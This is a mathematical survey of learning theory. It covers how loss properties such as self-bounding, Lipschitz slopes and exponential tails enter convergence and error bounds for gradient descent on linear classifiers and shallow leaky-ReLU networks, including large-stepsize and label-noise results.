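The hinge loss is not self-bounding because its slope stays at 1 as the loss falls to zero. At a margin of 0.99 the slope is 100 times the loss, and the ratio grows without bound as the margin approaches 1. The loss with 2 − 2√z has a slope of 0.1 at a margin of 100, which is ten times the limit in the 1/z condition, and this ratio also grows without bound. For the loss in the last row, the ratio of slope to loss is 1 + 2|z| at negative margins. This is unbounded, so the third implication needs the Lipschitz condition.

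The second row is a flattened polynomial loss, from a family that Wu and colleagues analyse alongside the logistic loss. Each loss in the family is (1 + z)^(−a) at positive margins. They make it linear at negative margins so that it is Lipschitz, because gradient descent with large steps can oscillate catastrophically on the exponential loss.

Some convex losses fit neither tail definition. Ji and colleagues construct one that decreases to zero while switching between exp(−z) and 1/z infinitely often. Because it is nonnegative, it still satisfies the 1/z condition with a finite constant.

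Recent theorems on logistic regression treat self-bounding and the exponential tail as separate assumptions. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) requires both to analyze SGD. In *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) use self-bounding to show that the loss surface is flat wherever the loss is small, and the exponential tail to infer a small loss from a small gradient. Self-bounding mainly affects the speed of training, while the tail also affects which separating classifier training approaches.

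## A proof that uses all five conditions

Frei and colleagues proved in 2021 that a network with one hidden layer, trained by SGD on data with some wrong labels, reaches an error rate not far above that of the best halfspace. Their proof adapts an old argument about the perceptron algorithm, which trains a linear classifier by adding y x to its weights whenever it misclassifies an example x with label y.

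Suppose that every input has length at most 1 and that some unit vector v separates the classes with separation margin γ. Each mistake raises the inner product of the weights with v by at least γ. Each mistake also raises the squared length of the weights by at most 1, because y(w·x) is zero or negative on a mistake. If the weights start at zero, then after k mistakes the inner product is at least kγ and the length is at most √k. An inner product with a unit vector cannot exceed the length, so kγ ≤ √k, and the algorithm makes at most 1/γ² mistakes.

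In 2018, Brutzkus and colleagues extended this argument to networks trained with the hinge loss on data that a halfspace classifies perfectly. When some labels are wrong, training cannot be expected to bring the average loss to zero, so Frei and colleagues compare the network with the best halfspace instead.

### The network and the data

The network has m hidden units, and its score is

f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x), with σ(u) = max(αu, u) and 0 < α ≤ 1.

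The function σ is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by the leak α. At α = 1 the network is a linear classifier. The ordinary ReLU has α = 0, which the theorem excludes. Each output weight aⱼ is 1/√m or −1/√m, chosen at random. Training changes only the hidden weights, which form a matrix W with one row wⱼ per unit. The length ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W.

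The leaky ReLU is homogeneous, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. It follows that σ'(u)·u = σ(u). Summing over the hidden units gives

W · ∇f(x) = f(x),

where the dot stands for multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up.

Training is online, so each SGD step draws a fresh example and uses it once. This means the current weights do not depend on the next example, so the expected slope on that example is the slope risk of the current network.

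OPT is the lowest error rate of any halfspace, and v\* is the unit vector of a halfspace that achieves it. The theorem does not restrict which labels are wrong, so an adversary may choose them after looking at the inputs. The inputs' average squared length must be at most B², and the probability that |v·x| exceeds t must be at most exp(−t/C) for every unit vector v.

The bound also depends on how many inputs lie close to the boundary of the best halfspace. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, measured this for linear classifiers with a soft-margin function φ, which satisfies

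P(|v\* · x| ≤ γ) ≤ φ(γ) for every γ between 0 and 1.

If every input lies at least γ₀ from the boundary, φ(γ) can be zero for γ below γ₀. If the density of the inputs along every direction is at most U, a property called anti-concentration, then φ(γ) = 2Uγ works. U is 1 for log-concave isotropic distributions, which have mean zero, identity covariance, and a density whose logarithm is concave. For the standard Gaussian, which is one of these, about 8 per cent of inputs lie within 0.1 of any such boundary, and the upper bound 2Uγ is 20 per cent.

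### The theorem

Let the step size η be at most 1/B², and let the loss meet the five conditions listed earlier, the first of which combines convexity with twice differentiability. For any γ between 0 and 1, there is a step, within a number of steps of order

(1 + ‖W₀‖) / (ηγ²(φ(γ) + OPT)²),

at which the error rate, averaged over the random draws of training examples, is at most

(2 / (α|ℓ'(0)|)) · [φ(γ) + OPT + (C/γ) · OPT · (1 + log(1/OPT))].

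The width m appears in neither expression, and the initial weights W₀ affect only the number of steps. The theorem therefore differs from proofs that need a very wide network whose weights stay close to their initial values. A wide enough network has weights that fit any labels for almost any set of inputs, so a limit on what the network can represent does not explain the result.

### The proof

The proof compares W with reference weights V, whose rows are

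vⱼ = sign(aⱼ) v\* / √m.

V has length 1. If half of the output weights are positive, a network with hidden weights V has the score ½(1 + α)(v\*·x), so it makes the same predictions as the best halfspace.

**Growth of the correlation.** Let u = y(v\*·x) be the margin of the best halfspace on an example. The reference weights satisfy

y ∇f(x) · V = s·u,

where s is the average derivative of the activation over the hidden units. It lies between α and 1 whatever the current weights are. A gradient step adds ηg y∇f(x) to the weights, where g = −ℓ'(z) is the slope at the network's own margin z. The step therefore changes the correlation W·V by ηgsu, an increase whenever the best halfspace is right and g is positive.

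To allow for the other examples, define a penalty ξ̂ that depends on u:

| Margin u of the best halfspace | Penalty ξ̂ |
|---|---|
| u ≥ γ | 0 |
| 0 ≤ u < γ | 1 |
| u < 0 | 1 + \|u\|/γ |

In all three rows su ≥ γ(α − ξ̂). (The paper's appendix misplaces a bracket in the last row and multiplies the whole of 1 + 1/γ by |u|.) Since g lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by it gives gsu ≥ γ(αg − ξ̂). Write Aₜ for the correlation at step t, averaged over training runs, Sₜ for the average slope risk, and ξ for the average penalty. Then

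Aₜ₊₁ ≥ Aₜ + ηγ(αSₜ − ξ).

As long as the slope risk stays above 2ξ/α, each step adds more than ηγξ to the correlation.

**Growth of the weights.** Expanding the square of the updated weights gives

‖Wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖Wₜ‖² + 2ηg · y(Wₜ·∇f(x)) + η²g²‖∇f(x)‖².

The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, but the sign must be plus, and the lines that follow treat it as plus. By homogeneity y(Wₜ·∇f(x)) equals the margin z, so the middle term is 2ηgz, which is at most 2η because the product of margin and slope never exceeds 1. The last term is at most η²‖x‖², which averages at most η²B² and hence at most η. The average squared length therefore grows by at most 3η per step. Let Nₜ be the square root of that average. Then

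N_T ≤ √(N₀² + 3ηT).

**The collision.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, W·V is at most ‖W‖‖V‖ = ‖W‖, and so A_T ≤ N_T. Suppose training starts at zero weights and the slope risk stays above 2ξ/α for T steps. Then ηγξT < √(3ηT), which requires

T < 3 / (ηγ²ξ²).

Within that many steps, the slope risk must have been 2ξ/α or less at least once. Nonzero initial weights can start with a correlation as low as −N₀, which increases the number of steps needed for this guarantee.

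The error rate is at most the slope risk divided by |ℓ'(0)|, so it is at most 2ξ/(α|ℓ'(0)|). We still need to bound ξ. Inputs near the boundary and errors of the best halfspace contribute at most φ(γ) + OPT. The term |u|/γ adds more when the wrong labels are far from the boundary. Errors with |u| up to C log(1/OPT) contribute at most OPT · C log(1/OPT) to the average of |u|, and the exponential tail limits the contribution of errors with larger |u| to C · OPT. Dividing by γ gives the last term of the theorem.

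As an easy case, suppose that every input has length at most 1 and lies at least 0.5 from the boundary of the best halfspace, that this halfspace misclassifies 0.1 per cent of the data, and that α is 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the penalty is at most 3 on a misclassified input and zero elsewhere, so ξ is at most 0.003. For the logistic loss, the error bound is 8 × 0.003, or 2.4 per cent. With η = 1 and a start at zero, reaching this bound takes at most about 1.3 million steps.

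The same inequalities give slightly more than the theorem states. Adding up the correlation bound over all steps shows that the average slope risk over the first T steps is at most

(1/α) · [ξ + √3/(γ√(ηT)) + 2N₀/(ηγT)].

Stopping at a random step therefore gives the guarantee on average, without the need to find the good step. In the example, taking a hundred times as many steps lowers the bound to 1.3 per cent.

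### Where each condition enters

Frei and colleagues assume all five conditions and do not examine weaker versions. The last column below comes from checking what each line of their proof needs.

| Condition | Where the proof uses it | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Convex and twice differentiable | Convexity keeps the slope at or above \|ℓ'(0)\| on every error; no line needs the second derivative | A slope of at least some c > 0 at every margin z ≤ 0, with a one-sided slope at each corner |
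| Decreasing | Multiplying by g keeps the inequality's direction, and Markov's inequality needs g ≥ 0 | No weaker form |
| 1-Lipschitz | The factor g does not enlarge the penalty, a step is not too long, and gz ≤ 1 for z below 1 | Any constant L, after dividing the loss by L |
| Positive slope at zero | The final division by \|ℓ'(0)\| | The same c as for convexity |
| Slope at most 1/z for z ≥ 1 | gz ≤ 1 in the growth of the weights | Slope at most a constant times z^(−b) for some b > 0, if the inputs have bounded length |

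The proof does not require a second derivative, so it also applies to the hinge loss. The hinge loss has a slope of magnitude 1 on every error, twice that of the logistic loss at zero, which halves the bound in the example to 1.2 per cent. This compares only upper bounds, so a network trained with the hinge loss need not make fewer errors.

The proof also works without convexity, provided that the slope stays away from zero on errors. For example, with c = 0.5 it covers a nonconvex loss that has slope 0.5 below a margin of −1, slope 1 from −1 to 1, and slope 0 above 1. This loss gives an extreme outlier half the weight of a mild one. The proof does not cover the sigmoid loss, whose slope approaches zero as the margin becomes more negative. If every margin is −6, every prediction is wrong, but the slope risk is only about 0.00002.

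The perceptron loss also fits, even though it is not classification-calibrated, as long as the training code uses slope 1 at a margin of exactly zero. An example with margin zero then has full weight, so online SGD moves off zero. With slope 0 there, training from zero weights would never start. The loss is not calibrated because a score of zero minimises its average at every input. This does not conflict with the theorem, because calibration concerns reaching the lowest possible error rate, while the theorem allows an error rate several times OPT.

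The 1/z condition is stronger than necessary. By homogeneity a margin is at most ‖W‖‖x‖, so if the slope falls like z^(−b) with b below 1, the term 2ηgz grows no faster than ‖W‖^(1−b). The length of the weights then grows at most like T^(1/(1+b)), which is still slower than T. With a fixed step size, the lower bound on the correlation reaches this upper bound on the length after a number of steps of order (1/(γξ))^(1+1/b). The exponent is 2 at b = 1, as in the theorem, and 3 at b = ½. As b goes to zero the number of steps goes to infinity, consistent with the failure of the linear loss, for which the correlation and the length can both grow in proportion to T.

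### What the bound gives on common distributions

The theorem leaves γ free, and Frei and colleagues choose it for the logistic loss in two cases. In the first, every input lies at least γ₀ from the boundary of the best halfspace. Setting γ = γ₀ then makes the soft-margin term zero, and the error rate is of order OPT/γ₀, up to a logarithmic factor. The number of steps is of order 1/(ηγ₀²OPT²).

Under anti-concentration, inputs may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. A larger γ increases the term for inputs near the boundary, 2Uγ, and a smaller γ increases the term for distant errors, OPT/γ. Setting γ = √OPT balances the two and gives an error rate of order √OPT, again up to a logarithmic factor. The corollary allows a number of steps of order 1/(ηOPT³), but substituting γ = √OPT and ξ of order √OPT into the collision argument gives the smaller order 1/(ηOPT²).

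A bound that scales with √OPT is weak when OPT is small. For example, if the inputs are Gaussian, the leak is 0.5, the loss is logistic and an adversary mislabels the 0.01 per cent of inputs farthest from the boundary, then the best γ is about 0.023, ξ is about 0.036, and the bound on the network's error rate is 29 per cent. Other polynomial-time algorithms are known to reach a fixed multiple of OPT on log-concave isotropic inputs, so the square root comes from this method, not from the difficulty of the problem.

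### The experiment with noisy Gaussians

Frei and colleagues also trained networks on a two-dimensional distribution that suits the theorem. The distribution mixes two Gaussian clusters of unit variance, centred at (−3, 0) with label −1 and at (3, 0) with label +1. They removed all points whose first coordinate is within 0.5 of zero, flipped the labels of all remaining points whose first coordinate is within b of zero, and flipped 10 per cent of the labels beyond b. The vector (1, 0) gives a best halfspace through the origin. At b = 2.04, this halfspace misclassifies 25 per cent of the data, while the best possible classifier misclassifies about 8 per cent.

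The network had 1,000 hidden units, a leak of 0.1 and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's weighted sum). The researchers trained it with SGD on 20,000 examples, using the logistic loss and a step size of 0.01. Every 100 steps they measured its accuracy on a validation set, and they kept the most accurate version, which is a practical way to find the step that the theorem proves exists. They averaged the results over ten runs at each noise level.

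For OPT up to 0.30, the network was almost exactly as accurate as the best halfspace, and for higher OPT the network was slightly more accurate. At OPT = 0.25 the decision boundary was nearly a straight line, so the network missed the pattern that would have cut its error rate to about a third. Changing the activation to tanh, varying the step size or the spread of the initial weights, or passing over the data 100 times hardly changed the average accuracy.

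With a leak of 0.1 and the logistic loss, the factor in front of the bracket is 40. OPT is at least 0.1 at every noise level, so the bound is always above 4, which is too large for the experiment to test. The network followed the halfspace far more closely than the theorem guarantees.

Comparison with a halfspace can also understate what a network learns. With trainable biases and output weights, the network came close to the best possible accuracy when the initial weights had variance 1/m, but learned a straight boundary when they had variance 1/m⁴. A theorem that holds for every initialization cannot distinguish these two cases. A network with three hidden layers and no biases also came close to the best possible accuracy. On a Gaussian distribution where the label is +1 below a V-shaped boundary and −1 above it, even the original kind of network clearly beat every halfspace.

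### Activations that are not homogeneous

The bound on the growth of the weights depends on W·∇f(x) = f(x), which fails for smooth activations such as the softplus, log(1 + exp(u)). Frei and Gu point out this limitation of the 2021 proof and propose a different approach.

The proof turns out to be close to their notion of proxy convexity, the earlier inequality ∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ G(w) − H(v). Let F be the average loss over the data, S(W) the slope risk, and R any positive number. Combining the inequality for the correlation with gz ≤ 1 gives

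∇F(W) · (W − RV) ≥ αγR · S(W) − (γRξ + 1).

This has the required form at the single comparison point RV. With R = 1/(γξ), their theorem on proxy-convex objectives bounds the slope risk by (2 + ε)ξ/α, nearly the same bound the collision argument gives. Homogeneity is still necessary, because the 1 on the right-hand side comes from W·∇F(W) ≥ −1.

Their alternative is a proxy version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. The standard inequality requires ‖∇F(w)‖² to be at least (μ/2)(F(w) − F\*) for some μ > 0, where F\* is the lowest value of F. A point with zero gradient must then be a global minimum, which is too much to ask of most networks. The proxy version replaces F by another function G and tolerates a slack ζ:

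‖∇F(w)‖^p ≥ (μ/2)(G(w) − ζ) for all w,

with p and μ positive. A point with zero gradient need only have G ≤ ζ.

If F is nonnegative and its gradient is Lipschitz with constant K, gradient descent with a step size η below 1/K reaches G ≤ ζ + ε at some step among the first

T = 2F(w₀) / (η(με/2)^(2/p)).

Each step lowers F by at least (η/2)‖∇F(w)‖². F starts at F(w₀) and cannot fall below zero, so the average of ‖∇F(w)‖² over T steps is at most 2F(w₀)/(ηT). At least one step has a squared gradient norm no larger than that average, and the proxy inequality implies that G is small when the gradient is small.

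For the network, the reference weights V supply the inequality. Let F be the average loss on the training set and G the average slope there. The length of a gradient is at least its inner product with any unit vector, so

‖∇F(W)‖ ≥ −∇F(W) · V = average of gsu ≥ γ(αG(W) − ξ),

where ξ is now the average penalty on the training set. This is a proxy PL inequality with p = 1, μ = 2αγ and slack ξ/α. Frei and Gu write the lower bound on y∇f(x)·V as holding for every training example, which is impossible for examples that the best halfspace gets wrong, since su is negative there. The average is all that the argument needs.

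The inequality requires a derivative of the activation between α and 1, and it makes no use of homogeneity. A smoothed leaky ReLU therefore qualifies. The other requirements change as well:

| Requirement | 2021 proof | Proxy PL proof |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous activation | yes | no |
| Activation with a Lipschitz derivative | no | yes |
| Loss with a bounded second derivative | no | yes |
| Nonnegative loss | no | yes |
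| Separate 1/z condition | yes | no |

The hinge loss therefore satisfies the conditions of the 2021 proof but not those of this one. The logistic loss satisfies both sets. For inputs of length at most B and an activation whose second derivative is at most H, the constant K for the logistic loss is at most B²(1/4 + H/√m). As the smoothed activation approaches the leaky ReLU, H grows without limit, and the guaranteed step size shrinks to zero for any fixed width.

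The argument bounds the error rate on the training set at the best step, so accuracy on new data needs a further argument. Frei and Gu show that proofs for deep ReLU networks near their initial weights use the same inequality with zero slack, although those proofs must also handle the ReLU's lack of a derivative at zero. Outside classification, *Beyond Linear Approximations* (2024) applies the inequality to gradient descent for pruning attention weights in transformer networks.

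### Near-homogeneous activations

Another repair keeps the perceptron argument and relaxes homogeneity. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, require only that

|σ(u) − σ'(u)u| ≤ κ for every u.

For the softplus, κ is log 2. Adding a linear term to such activations keeps their derivative above a positive α. Without that lower bound, hidden units can stop receiving any gradient and so stop learning. Cai and colleagues prove that, with logistic loss and linearly separable data, the average training loss falls towards zero for any width and any fixed step size, provided the step size is scaled with the width.

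The same relaxation works in the 2021 proof, which allows wrong labels. The term 2ηgz is then at most 2η(1 + κ√m), because with output weights of size 1/√m the deviations of the m units can add up to κ√m. The error bound is unchanged, but the number of steps now grows with the width. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using output weights of size 1/m.

*Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) extends the near-homogeneous case to SGD with more than two classes, from any initial weights. Separating an example from several wrong classes is harder because the activation can have a different derivative for each class. For inputs of length at most 1, the proof requires α > 1/(1 + γ), where α is the leak and γ is the separation margin. With a margin of 0.1, the leak must exceed 0.909, so the activation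 must be almost linear. The two-class theorem allows any positive leak.

The guarantee again concerns the best step in expectation. It also assumes separable training data, as does the result for leaky ReLU networks with adaptive step sizes in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025). These theorems show how a network fits data that a halfspace could fit, and they give no bound in terms of OPT when the labels conflict. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) lists three earlier proofs that, on separable data and under further assumptions, leaky ReLU networks with one hidden layer converge to a linear classifier.

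### Training until the wrong labels fit

The 2021 theorem uses each example once, so it does not cover a network that trains on the same noisy data until it fits every label. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) covers that case for a network with a smoothed leaky ReLU, trained on the logistic loss by full-batch gradient descent. The data form two clusters in p dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, and a small constant share of the labels, at most ρ, is wrong.

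They prove that the training loss can be made as small as desired, so that the network reproduces the wrong labels too, while its error rate on new data is at most

ρ + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C'p)),

where n is the number of training examples and C' is a constant. The error rate can thus come close to the noise rate itself, compared with a multiple of OPT or a square root in the 2021 theorem.

The proof requires the dimension p to be at least of order n² log n. In so many dimensions the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a step on one example barely changes the margins of the others. The central lemma shows that, throughout training, the largest slope of the loss on any training example is at most a constant times the smallest. A mislabelled example therefore cannot outweigh a correctly labelled one by more than that factor. A proxy PL inequality then shows that the average slope goes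 to zero. Because every training margin rises at each step, the bound holds at the final step and not only at the best one.

For the hinge loss, *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) needs a smaller dimension, with p only of order n. In that many dimensions, a halfspace can fit all the training labels, including the flipped ones, so a perceptron-style argument applies despite the label noise. Gradient descent reaches zero hinge loss after finitely many steps, and the norm of the weights stays within a constant factor of what the best separating halfspace would give. The network also predicts well on new data if the clusters are far enough apart relative to the number of flipped labels, but its error rate is at least one eighth if the signal separating them is only of order 1/p in the paper's scaling.

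## Self-bounding losses and the speed of training

The proof in the last section takes the size of the slope to be between 0 and 1 but doesn't relate it to the loss. The self-bounding condition, −ℓ'(z) ≤ Cℓ(z), bounds the slope's size by a constant multiple of the loss, so gradients shrink as the loss shrinks. Several theorems use this to show that fewer training steps or narrower networks are enough.

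### Slope and curvature shrink with the loss

For the logistic loss a longer chain holds, with constant 1 throughout:

ℓ''(z) ≤ −ℓ'(z) ≤ ℓ(z).

The logistic loss has a slope of magnitude p = 1/(1 + exp(z)) at margin z. Its second derivative is p(1 − p), which is at most p. The loss is −log(1 − p), which is at least p because log(1 − p) ≤ −p.

| Margin z | Curvature ℓ'' | Slope −ℓ' | Loss ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
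| −3 | 0.045 | 0.953 | 3.049 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.00665 | 0.00669 | 0.00672 |

For the exponential loss, all three quantities equal exp(−z), so the chain holds although the loss is not Lipschitz. The hinge loss violates the chain, since at z = 0.9 its slope has magnitude 1 and its loss is 0.1. No self-bounding loss can reach zero at a finite margin unless it is zero everywhere. The inequality keeps log ℓ from falling faster than C per unit of margin, so ℓ(z) ≥ ℓ(0) exp(−Cz) for z ≥ 0. The squared hinge loss is smooth but not self-bounding, because it reaches zero at z = 1.

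For a linear classifier on inputs of length at most 1, the chain carries over to the average loss L(w). Neither the length of its gradient nor its largest curvature exceeds L(w). *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* derives from this that log L has curvature at most 1 in every direction. A gradient step of size η therefore satisfies

log L(new w) ≤ log L(w) − η‖∇L(w)‖² · (1/L(w) − η/2),

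and no step size up to 2/L(w) can raise the loss. The classical limit uses the largest curvature anywhere, which is 1/4, and allows steps up to 8. Once the average loss is 0.01, steps up to 200 are safe.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, starting at zero, and one training example with x = 1 and label +1. With a constant step size of 1, gradient descent needs about 10,000 steps to bring the logistic loss down to 0.0001. With step size 1/L(w) it needs 10, because each step then adds nearly 1 to the margin. No step can add more than 1, since the slope's magnitude is at most the loss. The hinge loss lacks this property. At a margin of 0.9 its loss is 0.1 but its slope still has magnitude 1, so the same rule would move the weight by 10.

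### Wide networks

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, used self-bounding to reduce the number of hidden units that a convergence proof requires. Their proof relies on the neural tangent kernel. Near its initial weights W₀, a network's score is approximately

f(x; W₀) + ∇f(x; W₀) · (W − W₀),

which is linear in the change of the weights. The gradient ∇f(x; W₀) plays the part of the input, and the kernel is the inner product of these gradients for two inputs. As the network gets wider, the kernel approaches a fixed limit, and each hidden unit moves so little that the approximation stays good throughout training.

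The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with Gaussian initial weights, inputs of length 1 and fixed output weights ±1/√m. The main assumption is that, in the infinite-width limit, the gradients separate the two classes with margin γ. For a test error of ε with probability 1 − δ, the theorems require the following, up to constants and, in the first two rows, logarithmic factors:

| | Gradient descent on n examples | SGD, a fresh example per step |
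|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1/(γ²ε) | 1/(γ²ε) |
| Examples | 1/(γ⁴ε²) | 1/(γ²ε) |
| Hidden units | (log(n/δ) + log²(1/ε)) / γ⁸ | (log(1/δ) + log²(1/ε)) / γ⁸ |

The SGD guarantee applies to the error rate averaged over the steps. Earlier proofs needed the number of hidden units to grow polynomially in 1/ε, and one that Ji and Telgarsky cite needed it to grow as 1/ε¹⁴.

The proof tracks the distance to reference weights W̄. Expanding one gradient step gives

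‖Wₜ₊₁ − W̄‖² = ‖Wₜ − W̄‖² − 2η∇L(Wₜ)·(Wₜ − W̄) + η²‖∇L(Wₜ)‖².

By the tangent inequality for networks, the inner product is at least L(Wₜ) − L̃ₜ(W̄), where L̃ₜ is the loss of the linear approximation around Wₜ. Self-bounding enters in the last term. Let S be the average slope on the training examples. The gradient is no longer than S, so for step sizes η ≤ 1,

η²‖∇L(Wₜ)‖² ≤ η²S² ≤ ηS ≤ ηL(Wₜ).

The second inequality uses S ≤ 1, which is the Lipschitz condition, and the third is self-bounding. The squared gradient thus costs at most half of the progress that the middle term provides:

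ηL(Wₜ) ≤ ‖Wₜ − W̄‖² − ‖Wₜ₊₁ − W̄‖² + 2ηL̃ₜ(W̄).

Summing these inequalities over T steps cancels all the distances except the first and last. Because the logistic loss has an exponential tail, some W̄ at a distance λ of order log(1/ε)/γ has L̃ₜ(W̄) ≤ ε/4, ignoring the dependence on n and δ. The average training loss is then at most ε after 2λ²/(ηε) steps. With the Lipschitz condition alone, the last term of each inequality could be as large as η², so the step size would have to be of order ε and the number of steps of order 1/ε².

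The required number of hidden units depends on how far each unit moves, which is at most η/√m times the sum of S over all steps. A perceptron-style argument bounds η times that sum by 4λ/γ, which is logarithmic in 1/ε. Earlier proofs bounded the sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which adds a factor of √T and makes the required width polynomial in 1/ε.

The required width depends polylogarithmically on ε, n and δ, but it is still very large. For a margin of γ = 0.1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and a training loss of 0.1, the theorem requires about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ hidden units. Lowering the target loss to 0.01 multiplies this width by only 1.56. The width also depends on the data through the margin. If the labels are random, Ji and Telgarsky show that γ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, so the required width grows at least like n⁴.

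### Steps so large that the loss first rises

In the wide-network theorem the step size is at most 1. In 2024, Wu and colleagues allowed any constant step size η for logistic regression on n inputs of length at most 1 that a linear classifier separates with margin γ. When gradient descent starts from w = 0 with a large step size, the loss oscillates at first. If η is at least 1, the average loss drops to 1/η within a number of steps of order max(η, n)/γ². It then decreases at every later step, and after t further steps it is of order 1/(γ²ηt), up to logarithmic factors.

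A larger step therefore lengthens the oscillation but speeds up everything after it. For a budget of T steps, with T at least of order n/γ², the choice η = γ²T/120 balances the two, and the final loss is at most

480 log²(γ⁴T²) / (γ⁴T²).

With γ = 0.1, n = 100 and 12 million steps, the step size is 1,000 and the bound is 0.000018. A step size of 1.44, small enough to rule out oscillation from the start, gives a bound of 0.00085. The faster rate requires oscillation. Wu and colleagues construct a data set of two points on which gradient descent with a constant step size has a loss of at least c/t if the loss never rises.

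The proof again tracks the distance to a reference point, but splits that point into two parts, one of which is u₂ = (η/2γ)w\*, where w\* is the unit vector that separates the data. The squared-gradient term is at most η²S, since S ≤ 1, and the term from u₂ is at most −η²S, so their sum is at most zero for any η. The oscillating phase therefore needs only a Lipschitz loss. The steady decrease afterwards needs a self-bounding loss, and the 1/T² rate also needs an exponential tail. For a flattened polynomial loss that falls like 1/z, the best step size improves the rate from T^(−1/3) to T^(−1/2).

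The oscillation may be shorter than this theorem allows. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, prove that for two-dimensional inputs it lasts at most about n/γ + 1/γ² steps, up to a logarithmic factor, however large η is, once η is large enough. The region of low loss widens in proportion to the distance along w\*. Gradient descent can keep missing this region only by jumping across it, and each jump multiplies the component of w along w\* by at least 1 + γ². After enough steps, the loss can then be made as small as desired by increasing η. They also construct data sets on which the oscillation lasts about as long as the bound allows. Whether such a bound holds in higher dimensions is an open question, though on 256 images of handwritten digits, raising the step size did not lengthen the oscillation.

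In these theorems, a smaller loss does not necessarily mean better accuracy. Once the average logistic loss falls below (log 2)/n, every training example is classified correctly, and scaling up the weights is enough to lower the loss further.

Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² removes this loophole, because the best weights are then finite. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is of order 1/λ, and small steps need a number of steps of order log(1/ε)/λ to come within ε of the minimum. In their 2025 paper on the penalised problem, Wu and colleagues prove that larger steps improve this:

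| Penalty | Step size | Steps to come within ε |
|---|---|---|
| λ up to order γ²/n² | order γ/√λ | log(1/ε) / (γ√λ) |
| λ up to order γ² | order (γ²/λ)^(1/3) | log(1/ε) / (γλ)^(2/3) |

If λ is one millionth and γ is treated as a constant, the factor in front of log(1/ε) falls from a million to 1,000 in the first case, the same as for Nesterov's momentum method. In the second case it falls to 10,000, but the condition does not depend on n, so the penalty can be large enough that the best weights misclassify some training examples. The step size η can no longer be arbitrarily large. Under further assumptions on the data, gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point if η exceeds a constant times 1/(λ log(1/λ)).

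### Steps that grow as the loss falls

A constant step size has to suit both the beginning and the end of training. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* instead divides a constant η by the current loss, so the step size ηₜ is approximately η/L(wₜ). For the exponential loss, this is the same as running gradient descent on log L with constant step size η. The gradient of log L is ∇L/L, and its norm is at most 1 because the slope of the loss never exceeds the loss itself. Self-bounding therefore makes log L Lipschitz, although the exponential loss is not.

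After 1/γ² steps, the average of the weights so far has loss at most exp(−γ²η/4). Since η can be arbitrarily large, 1/γ² steps are enough to reach any target loss, though the loss may oscillate along the way. If n may be exponentially large in 1/γ², no method that combines gradients of the full training set can find a separating classifier in fewer steps, up to a constant factor. This step count matches the perceptron's bound of 1/γ² mistakes.

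The 2026 paper on exponential convergence avoids oscillation with a step-size schedule fixed in advance. Let Sₜ be γ² times the sum of the step sizes up to step t. Once log² Sₜ₋₁ exceeds 2, the next step size is Sₜ₋₁/(2 log² Sₜ₋₁), which keeps every step within the safe range derived above. Each step then increases log S by about γ²/(2 log² S), so (log S)³ grows at a roughly constant rate. As a result, the loss falls like exp(−c t^(1/3)), up to a polynomial factor. This is slower than exponential decay in t, and the schedule requires knowing γ.

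| Step size for logistic regression | Steps to reach loss ε | Can the loss rise? | Loss property used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, constant | 1/(γ²ε) | no | smoothness |
| Large, constant, ε below order 1/n | 1/(γ²√ε) | yes | Lipschitz, self-bounding, exponential tail |
| Small η divided by the loss | log(1/ε)/γ² | no | curvature at most the loss |
| Large η divided by the loss | 1/γ² | yes | Lipschitz and convex after the transformation |
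| Growing schedule | log³(1/ε)/γ² | no | slope and curvature at most the loss |

The rates leave out constants and some logarithmic factors. For SGD, the same paper sets the step size to the smaller of 1/ε and 1 divided by the loss on the example drawn. SGD then reaches an average loss of ε in at most (2n/γ²) log²(4n/ε) steps in expectation. The proof reuses the cancellation from the wide-network theorem, η²(ℓ')² ≤ η²ℓ² ≤ ηℓ.

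### Convergence without self-bounding

Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa (2025), in *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses*, challenge the importance of self-bounding. They prove that gradient descent with any constant step size also converges on separable data for many losses that lack the property. A Fenchel–Young loss for two classes comes from a convex function φ on the interval from 0 to 1, called its potential:

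ℓ(z) = largest value of −μz − φ(μ) over μ between 0 and 1.

The maximizing μ is the steepness of the loss at z. The potential μ log μ + (1 − μ) log(1 − μ) gives the logistic loss, and μ² − μ gives the modified Huber loss, which is (1 − z)²/4 for z between −1 and 1, zero above 1 and −z below −1.

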